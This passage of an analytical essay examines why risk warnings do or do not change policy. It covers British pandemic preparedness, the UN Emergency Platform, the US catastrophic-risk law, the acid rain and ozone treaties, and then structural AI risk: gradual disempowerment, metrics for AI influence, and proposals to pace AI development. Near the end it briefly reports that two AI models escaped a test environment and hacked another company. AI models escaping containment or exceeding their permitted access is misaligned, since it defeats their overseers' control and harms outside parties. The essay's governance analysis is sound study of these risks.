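Covid-19 emerged three months later, leaving too little time for the board's warning to change preparations. There was more time to act on the earlier warnings, and Britain is a good place to look for their effect because it had done much of what risk reports recommend. It had published a national risk register since 2008, with pandemic influenza among the gravest risks. A 2004 law required councils, police forces and health bodies to assess local risks and plan for emergencies.

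The register coincided with spending on preparations. By 2013 the government had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, an influenza drug that doesn't work against coronaviruses. But the 2017 register assumed that an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain. More than 200,000 people there have since died with Covid-19 on their death certificates.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, focused on coping with deaths from influenza instead of stopping a disease from spreading. She also called the system "labyrinthine" because responsibility was divided among so many bodies. The government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus, but by June 2020 officials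 had completed only 8 of the 22 resulting recommendations.

This supports parts of two explanations. Officials bought the wrong things because they followed a poor official scenario, which is a version of the weak-model explanation. The blurred responsibilities fit the third explanation, that no one in particular was told to act. Powerful interests seem to have mattered less, although preparing for a no-deal Brexit took staff away from pandemic work.

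In 2015 South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. It then changed its laws so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency and officials could trace contacts more easily. Britain rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, and the participants raised quarantine and contact tracing, but this led to little action. The countries differ in many ways, but the small real outbreak changed preparations much more than the simulated one.

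The best counterexample is CEPI, a fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases. The Forum founded it with the governments of Norway and India and two charitable foundations, and they launched it at Davos in 2017 with $460 million. In January 2020 it was already funding work on Covid-19 vaccines. But its founders were responding to the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, and the meetings at Davos probably contributed more to its creation than the annual ranking did.

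Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether any of these reports changed a government's budget, stockpile or staffing. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) looked back over two decades and credited leaders' collective efforts for the risks that had been managed well. This is the publisher's own judgement about the risks, and it does not test the report's influence.

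### An owner for global shocks: the Emergency Platform

In 2021 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "Emergency Platform" for crises that spread across countries and sectors. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) describes the platform as a set of protocols, not a permanent body. Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to activate it, after consulting others, whenever a shock was severe and far-reaching enough. He counted two such shocks so far this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022.

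After activating the platform, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and scientists. They would commit money, expertise or policy changes and have to accept accountability for delivering them. The UN agencies involved would report to him on their part of the response.

This would have made the Secretary-General responsible for handling global shocks, but with little power to do so. He could mostly have called a meeting and asked for pledges. He couldn't have ordered a government to release grain or share vaccines, and the proposal stressed that he would respect national sovereignty. Norbert Häring, a hostile commentator, greatly overstated this power when he described it as the power to declare a global state of emergency.

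Governments did not accept even this plan. Häring (2024), in *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped from the Pact*, reports that it disappeared from the draft Pact for the Future days before world leaders met to adopt the Pact in September 2024. The adopted text, which the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reproduces, asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities". It also tells him not to duplicate the work of other UN bodies.

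Guterres still presented the Pact as including measures for an "immediate and co-ordinated response to complex shocks", according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*. *Summit of the Future success or tepid failure*, by GNDR, a network of civil society groups that work on disasters, more accurately describes the Pact as committing to consider how to strengthen the response.

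By mid-2025 a UN task team had mapped the existing mechanisms and written a short paper. *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, from IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, adds that Guterres promised new operating procedures by December 2025 and a second risk report by December 2026. The first report could not have influenced the Pact, because the UN released it more than nine months after the summit. The survey form shows that the UN had planned to launch it beforehand (United Nations, 2024). IISD reports that when ministers reviewed the Pact in July 2026, they looked to a further review in 2028 to turn its actions into measurable outcomes.

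Guterres proposed himself as the person who would act through the platform, but governments kept the subject and removed the authority. This counts against the idea that a warning needs only a named person to act on it. The second explanation fits better, if a government's control over its own decisions counts as an interest.

### A duty to assess: the US Act of 2022

Congress took a different approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the law had support from both parties and defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction.

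Unlike *Global 2000*, which President Carter ordered, this assessment was required by a statute, which also requires a new one every ten years. Van Abel and her colleagues at RAND assessed the risks from asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. For each, they described the causes, estimated the likelihood and consequences where they could, and listed ways to reduce the danger.

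The assessment was due in December 2023 and came out in October 2024. The law also requires a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and then an exercise to test it. The strategy was due within 180 days of the assessment, so its deadline fell in April 2025, when members of the Trump administration were talking about abolishing FEMA.

The Act specifies who must carry it out, under what authority, and what they must do, but it only requires them to write documents and hold an exercise. An agency could comply fully without making any catastrophe less likely or buying any supplies. Congress can question officials who miss a deadline, but the law sets no penalty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* calls the Act a blueprint for assessing catastrophic risks, but concludes that no government is yet systematically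 trying to understand them.

### Would a duty to respond help?

A legal duty can achieve little if nobody enforces it. The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and required them to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks by June 2012. Only about a fifth declared they had met the deadline, and the others faced no penalty.

A narrower duty might work better, requiring a government to respond publicly to each recommendation by a set date, either accepting it with a budget and a named official or explaining why not. Hallett recommended something similar for emergency exercises, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

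To test whether a legal duty to respond helps, researchers could compare countries that run similar exercises with and without one. Three years after each exercise, independent auditors would check how many recommendations the government had carried out. They would inspect warehouses and staff lists, because a government under a duty to respond has a reason to call unfinished work complete. Cygnus, which carried no such duty, provides a rough baseline, with 8 of 22 recommendations completed in almost four years.

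The comparison should include dangers that haven't struck recently, such as a long failure of the power grid. After Covid-19, governments may prepare for pandemics whether or not a law obliges them to. If countries with such a law also carry out more of the recommendations for the grid, the law is probably making a difference. If they do better only on pandemics, they may be reacting to the last disaster, as South Korea did after MERS.

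## Where systems science did become binding rules: acid rain and ozone

Governments accepted binding limits on established industries to address acid rain and ozone depletion, which went much further than a duty to assess risks or respond to advice. In both cases, the limits came from research on a large system with many interacting parts.

### From a flat cut to critical loads

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that Europe's sulphur emissions were making Sweden's rain more acidic. When Sweden raised the issue at the OECD, most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries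 then studied how sulphur travels, and their scientists produced "blame matrices", which show how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country.

A 1979 convention on air pollution set no numerical limits on emissions. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, they did this without a model linking emissions to their effects. A flat percentage is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur falls. An amount that does no harm where limestone soils neutralise the acid can kill fish in areas with granite soils.

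A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can take without lasting harm, as far as scientists know at the time. In 1988 the governing body of the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution decided to base the next negotiations on critical loads and asked every country to map its own.

The RAINS model combined these maps with data on pollution and costs. Researchers began building it in 1983 at IIASA, an institute near Vienna. The model estimates each country's emissions from its fuel use, then uses a matrix to calculate how much sulphur lands on each square of a map of Europe. It also includes the cost of each way to cut emissions, such as burning cleaner coal or filtering the smoke, and can search for the cheapest set of cuts that keeps deposition within chosen limits.

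In a made-up example, countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur a year. Cutting a unit costs $1 million in A and $1.5 million in B.

| | Share of A's emissions that lands here | Share of B's emissions that lands here | Deposition now | Critical load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake in B | 20% | 10% | 30 | 18 |
| Forest in A | 10% | 20% | 30 | 21 |

If both countries cut by the same percentage, protecting the lake requires a 40% cut and costs $100 million. If A instead cuts *x* units and B cuts *y*, 0.2*x* + 0.1*y* must be at least 12 to protect the lake, and 0.1*x* + 0.2*y* must be at least 9 to protect the forest. The cheapest solution is for A to cut 50 units and B to cut 20, which costs $80 million.

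A has reason to object. It pays $50 million instead of the $40 million it would pay under equal cuts, mainly to protect B's lake, and its own forest receives 21 units of sulphur instead of 18. B's cost falls from $60 million to $30 million. B could pay A the extra $10 million and still save $20 million, but the real negotiators had no fund for such payments.

### What negotiators changed in 1994

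Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, report that negotiators first planned to follow the 30% cut with a uniform 60% cut. Sample calculations persuaded them that targeted cuts would protect more ecosystems and save several billion euros a year. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to compare several scenarios. In one, 7% of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical loads, down from 30% in 1990. "With minor alterations", this scenario became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann both led work on the model, so their account of its success is not independent.

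The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) shows more of the bargaining. Countries promised to respect critical loads in the long term, but only "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs". The national emission ceilings are binding, but the map of critical loads is a recommendation. As a first step, the model calculated the cuts needed to close at least 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical loads. In the example, A would cut 30 units and B would cut 12. A country whose ceiling didn't match the model's figure had to "make every effort" to accept a new one, which suggests that negotiators expected some ceilings to be too weak. Very large countries could concentrate their cuts in regions whose sulphur crossed borders.

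The map itself involved a political choice. For each square, it shows the highest deposition that would still protect all but the most sensitive 5% of ecosystems. Scientists could estimate that figure, but they couldn't determine scientifically whether leaving 5% unprotected was acceptable.

The protocol has all four parts of a policy lever, though the check on compliance is weak. Governments must keep to their ceilings and set sulphur limits for large new power plants and other big furnaces, so the rules apply to individual plants. A committee reviews compliance, but it can only report and make recommendations.

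### Did the treaties reduce the sulphur?

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% since their peak, as Grennfelt and colleagues report, but the treaties don't account for all of this decline. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only when industry collapsed around 1990. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) reports that Britain refused to sign the 1985 agreement and still cut its emissions by 37% by 1993, more than the agreement required. The countries that signed cut theirs by about 48% overall, but they may have signed because they already planned to make cuts.

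*The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction* (Finus and Tjøtta, 2003) compared the protocol's 1994 targets with the cuts each country would have made purely in its own interest, and concluded that the protocol was not a major advance. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) found no significant effect of the sulphur protocols on emissions. Elisabeth Isaksen re-examined the question in 2020, and it remains open.

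In the United States, Congress passed new acid rain legislation before the government's integrated assessment was complete, according to *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*. The law let power companies trade emission permits, and American sulphur emissions fell by about 80% between 1980 and 2015. So governments could regulate sulphur without a model like RAINS. In Europe, there is good evidence that RAINS affected how countries divided the cuts, but much less evidence that it led them to cut more.

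### Ozone: limits on a list of chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. There, sunlight releases their chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, it makes little difference which country emits them, so negotiators didn't need a blame matrix to trace damage in one country to emissions from another.

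The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits each country's production and consumption of listed substances rather than setting a target for the ozone layer. The list at first covered five CFCs and three halons (gases used in fire extinguishers). The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could check factories and customs records instead of millions of leaking refrigerators.

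The protocol weights each substance by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. CFC-11 counts as 1 and CFC-113 as 0.8. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 had a weighted total of 1,400. To halve it, the country could give up all its CFC-113 and 300 tonnes of CFC-11, or choose another combination that was cheaper for its industries.

Under the Montreal Protocol's original schedule, rich countries had to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut them by 20% and, within about ten years, by 50%. The 50% cut was a compromise between the United States, which wanted deeper cuts, and the European Community, which wanted smaller ones. That cut would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. But the protocol allowed a large majority of its members to tighten the limits on listed substances without every country ratifying the change. In 1990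 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996.

Poorer countries that used little of these chemicals had ten extra years to comply. From 1990, a fund financed by rich countries paid their additional costs, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

### Why the industry changed its position

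A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Producers spent years disputing the science, and DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 an American industry group accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

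DuPont had several reasons to change its mind. The evidence was getting stronger, and American producers feared strict rules at home that wouldn't apply to their European competitors. A company with substitutes to sell could also gain from a ban on CFCs. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could give them up more easily than a coal company could give up coal.

### What scientists couldn't yet explain

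In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this hole, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, air currents or the solar cycle had caused it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying from southern Chile to find the cause. Within weeks, the researchers reported that ozone had dropped sharply where the concentration of a reactive chlorine compound rose. In March 1988 an international panel attributed the hole to CFCs.

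The ozone layer is now recovering slowly. In 2022 a scientific panel convened by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the protocol. Monitoring helps ensure that they do. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was producing CFC-11 despite the ban. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

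### Credible, relevant and legitimate

"Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development" (David Cash and colleagues, 2003) found that research is more likely to influence decisions when the people involved consider it credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to a choice they face) and legitimate (produced fairly, with respect for their interests and values). Improving one of these can weaken another. For example, letting governments choose the experts may make a report more legitimate but less credible.

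RAINS did well on all three. Countries supplied and checked their own data, and negotiators could usually find out within minutes what a particular cut would cost. IIASA had funding from both sides of the Cold War, which made the model hard to dismiss as the work of one country. By contrast, many people in poorer countries saw the planetary boundaries as illegitimate, and World3 couldn't be used to work out what any particular government should do.

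But the three conditions came partly from research on air pollution treaties, so these treaties can only illustrate the idea, not test it independently. People may also find a model credible because they like its results. For a fair test, researchers would have to ask negotiators how credible they found a model before it showed how much each country would pay.

### What the two cases mean for the four explanations

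The acid rain and ozone agreements count against the view that governments ignored other warnings simply because the models were weak. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol even though ozone models had failed to predict the Antarctic hole. But scientists could test claims about acid rain and ozone much sooner than they could test World3's. By the mid-1990s, about 100 stations in 33 countries were measuring Europe's air and rain, while the collapse World3 projected was still decades away.

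Those who stood to lose from limits influenced when countries acted and how far they went. Norway, which received more sulphur than it sent abroad, pushed for early cuts, while Britain, whose pollution blew to other countries, resisted them. But both countries, like the CFC producers, eventually accepted limits. Industry opposition can therefore delay a rule without preventing it, especially when companies can sell a substitute.

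The successes also fit the view that someone in particular must be told to act, since both treaties eventually gave governments specific amounts to cut. But governments had to want cuts before they would negotiate the amounts. The 1979 convention on air pollution and the 1985 convention on ozone set no amounts, and adding them took several more years of research and bargaining.

Neither treaty required a society to abandon the goal of economic growth. Their emission ceilings achieved a great deal, although such limits aren't among the deepest of Donella Meadows's leverage points. Her supporters can still point to slow changes in how people saw the problems. The first binding sulphur cut came 18 years after Odén's article, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. A fair test of conceptual influence should allow about that long.

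### Were these easier problems?

The rules on acid rain and ozone may have succeeded more because of the nature of the problems than because of the science. Power plants could filter their emissions and still produce electricity, and refrigerators could keep food cold without CFCs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. No government has had such favourable figures for ending economic growth, and few have had them for cutting carbon dioxide without other countries doing the same.

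Ammonia also causes acid rain, but it comes mostly from farms. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set national limits on ammonia emissions using critical loads and a later version of RAINS, so negotiators had the same treaty institutions and much the same science as for sulphur. Grennfelt and colleagues report that Europe's ammonia emissions had fallen by only 20 to 30% by 2019. Good models and definite national limits were evidently not enough to produce cuts as large as those for sulphur.

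The comparison can't show whether the main obstacle was the farmers' political influence or the difficulty of controlling manure on millions of farms. Researchers could learn more by comparing large pig and poultry farms, which need an environmental permit under EU law, with cattle farms, which don't. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, has a similar gap. It doesn't limit nitrous oxide, even though Ravishankara and colleagues calculated in 2009 that human emissions of the gas, much of it from fertilised soil, were doing more damage to the ozone layer than those of any other gas.

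## Structural AI risk research: which lessons carry over

Some AI researchers see the Montreal Protocol as a reason for hope. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, name it among the agreements that held off unintended effects of new technologies. They wanted people to study how AI can cause harm without anyone intending it.

### Harm without an attacker or a malfunction

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about AI risk, most work on the subject concerned misuse or accidents. Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, an AI system does something its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition around a technology.

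To tell whether a risk is structural, Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine that one person had behaved differently. A criminal who gives up can prevent misuse, and an engineer who takes more care can prevent an accident. A structural risk stays about the same, because the next person in that position faces the same pressure. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

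In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, so a better camera would not have helped, though commentators blamed the vision system. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make it look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

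AI can also change the pressures people face. If it helped one country find another's missile submarines, each side might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if nothing malfunctioned and neither side wanted a war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that international norms for AI would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. These requirements are close to the definition of a policy lever, which includes a quantity and a way to check it. They also noted that there is no legitimate authority above countries to impose a rule, but they didn't propose a specific line.

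### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most developed structural account, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would break down if they failed to meet people's needs for long.

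A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives it a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so other things also keep a state responsive.

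AI could weaken this dependence without any AI system seeking power. Workers receive about 60% of American output, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If companies replace workers with AI, people lose their main source of income, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxes AI companies and automates its police depends less on its citizens. Firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose to faster competitors.

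Repairing one system can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while having less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in extinction.

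### Is this a separate risk?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, disputes that people would lose power if they lost their wages. People also own companies, land and data centres. If AI systems own nothing, all income still goes to people, and if AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. The paper therefore expects extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It argues that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and that they are few enough to coordinate.

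One critic guesses that, if engineers have made AI do what its users want, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with harmful aims of its own. For most people, a world where a few hundred owners hold all the power would be much like the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the remedies differ, because spreading ownership more widely would help against inequality even if people no longer had jobs.

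The critic also suggests leaving the problem until later, since a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond. The groundwater basin is a reason for caution, because it also declined gradually, yet people were pumping almost twice the sustainable rate by the time they learned of the shortage. Kulveit and colleagues think delay would be worse with AI, because people would be losing the institutions they need to respond.

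In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback and leave out the conflict that AI would provoke. In the basin, this would be like assuming that nobody pumps less as the water runs low. People may also react to AI they merely expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

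Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome it. Neither side has measured how strong the resistance or the pressure would be. If Jedlička is right, the future is less predictable but not necessarily safer, because a violent backlash could also do great harm.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, is also very unsure how likely these scenarios are. It considers the problem potentially very important but can't identify the best interventions, so it mainly recommends more research. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

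### The proposals as policy levers

Kulveit and colleagues do list many possible measures. The table applies the parts of a policy lever to some of them.

| Proposal | Who must act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Track how much output and how many decisions come from AI | No one in particular | Who collects the data, and what should happen at a given value |
| Require human oversight of critical decisions | Organisations that use AI | Which decisions are critical, and what counts as oversight |
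| Tax AI revenue progressively | Companies that earn it | The rates, and how to separate AI revenue from other revenue |
| Encourage norms that favour human influence | Everyone | Any penalty for ignoring them |
| Develop AI delegates to argue for people's interests | No one in particular | Who pays for them and who controls them |
| Study how to align whole societies with human interests | Researchers | What success would look like |

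The tax on AI revenue comes closest to being workable, because tax offices already have the authority to collect money and punish evasion. But AI revenue is hard to measure. Suppose a bank earns $100 million from loans, its AI screens the applications, and its staff make the final decisions. Its accountants could defend almost any figure for AI revenue and would choose a low one. A tax on all profits would be easier to collect but wouldn't discourage the bank from replacing staff.

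The proposals also concern people outside AI laboratories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds no single agent or defining event behind gradual loss of control, and concludes that much of the work of addressing it would be managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs. Employment and welfare ministries are therefore a more natural audience than AI developers for this part of the problem.

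Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies could be those where people have least influence.

### Does any number track the harm?

If weak models kept earlier warnings out of policy, the lesson would be to measure the problem better before asking for limits. Carbon budgets are useful because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, whoever causes them. A similar measure for AI would rise as people lost influence and stay the same if AI spread without reducing their influence.

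The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the threshold does not reflect how deeply a society has come to rely on a model. A small model that every large bank used to approve loans could fall below the threshold, while a huge model that hardly anyone used would exceed it.

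The significance of a fixed compute threshold also changes quickly. According to Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer training models at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about a year and a half. Better methods also let other developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. The threshold is still useful in practice because it identifies a company and applies before a model is released.

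Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, uses reach instead, applying its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach is closer to a measure of dependence, but a program that advises a few hundred judges could matter more than a shopping site with 50 million customers.

Kulveit and colleagues include labour's share of income in their list of measures. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while that share falls from 60% to 40%, wages rise from 60 to 80. Workers are richer but have a smaller share of income, which fits the idea of relative disempowerment.

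Labour's share of income stops being informative when it falls to zero. It could be zero in a country where citizens own all the companies equally, in one where a single family owns them, or in one where AI systems control them and spend the income on their own purposes. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore measure AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's. Labour's share could also stay at 60% while employees did little except approve what an AI recommended.

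Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes a more direct measure of delegation. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index covers one activity at one company, so it is better evidence of how fast AI may improve than of the influence of workers or voters. If a law capped the AI-led share at 30%, a company could comply by naming an employee leader of each project.

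None of these numbers tracks the harm the way cumulative carbon emissions track warming, and a single number may never do so. The ozone treaty combined different chemicals into one total by weighting each tonne by the damage it does to the ozone layer. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to know whether people lose more influence when a court hands a decision to AI or when an advertising agency does.

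Researchers could start with a narrower measure, such as how often staff catch an AI's wrong recommendations. With an agency's agreement, they could insert 100 wrong recommendations into the cases its staff review, and correct any the staff missed before anyone acted on them. If the staff catch 90, people still control the decisions, but if they catch only 10, they are mostly signing what the AI produces. Repeating this every year in benefits offices, banks and hospitals would show whether people were losing control of these decisions, which can't be seen from labour's share of income or the amount of computation used to train AI.

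### Acting before the measurements are ready

Waiting for such data is risky. Kolt and colleagues treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small fault can spread widely. For example, companies build many products on the same few models, so one defect can reach all of them. By the time regulators fully understand a danger, it may be too late to stop it.

Whether their argument holds depends on how fast losses grow. In a made-up case, a fault in a trading program has cost investors $1 million, and a complete study would take six months. Temporary safeguards during the study would cost $2 million a month, or $12 million in total. If the losses double every month, they reach $64 million by the end of the study, so acting now is much cheaper. If they grow by only $1 million a month, they reach $7 million, and the safeguards cost more than they save.

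A regulator therefore needs to know early whether losses are multiplying, even if nobody knows their final size. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely a system is connected to others. They leave future work to set the thresholds at which regulators should step in, so their advice is more about when to apply a rule than what it should require.

They also want rules that officials can adapt as AI changes, but such rules can be easy to revoke. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, one of their examples, was easy to modify, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The social cost of carbon was vulnerable for the same reason.

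### Who would support a limit?

If powerful interests block action, researchers should look for companies, workers and governments that would gain from a rule. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called for action in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one version of which has 1,171 signatories. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that each is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress.

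The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the warning came from inside the industry it concerned. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. This incident may have persuaded more people to sign, much as an outbreak of MERS led South Korea to change its preparations for epidemics.

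The letter is addressed to someone and requests an action, but it specifies no quantity. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories agree on little. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had urged people in 2019 to start discussing rules during a period of "relative calm", but seven years later the signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools.

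In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the companies are to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord names who must act and provides a kind of check, but like companies' science-based targets, it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

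Limits on AI development would be easier to enforce because, as with the ozone treaty, they would apply to only a few companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. Inspectors could visit their data centres, as officials once checked CFC factories. But advanced models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, while CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's. Developers can also copy a model easily, so limiting the number of new models wouldn't limit how many jobs or decisions people hand over to existing ones.

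In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. He acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Such accusations are a reason to examine the details, but not to reject every rule a company supports, since DuPont also stood to gain from a ban on CFCs.

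*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Under one of them, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This fits the advice of people who think warnings fail because no one in particular has to act. It would need a law and a penalty to become a full policy lever.

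The length of a delay can be misleading. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks and adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The table gives median estimates from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
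|---|---|
| Training starts six weeks later, but research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months |

The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland, who favours pausing AI research altogether, thinks it slightly understates the effect of the six-week postponement. They still show why a negotiator should ask what a measure delays as well as how long it lasts. Even the longest delay would address gradual disempowerment only indirectly, by giving institutions more time to adapt. Companies could meanwhile keep replacing staff with the models they already had.

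The interests explanation predicts that companies will keep voluntary delays only while the delays do little harm to their business. If a competitor pulls ahead and Anthropic still keeps its 14-day waiting period after each new model, that would count against the prediction.

### Changing what institutions aim at

Slowing the race would not satisfy people who think the deeper problem lies in society's goals. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments once AI can match people at most tasks. They keep responding to the most visible crisis, which uses up the money and experts they need for slower dangers. As AI takes over more decisions, officials lose the ability to question the AI.

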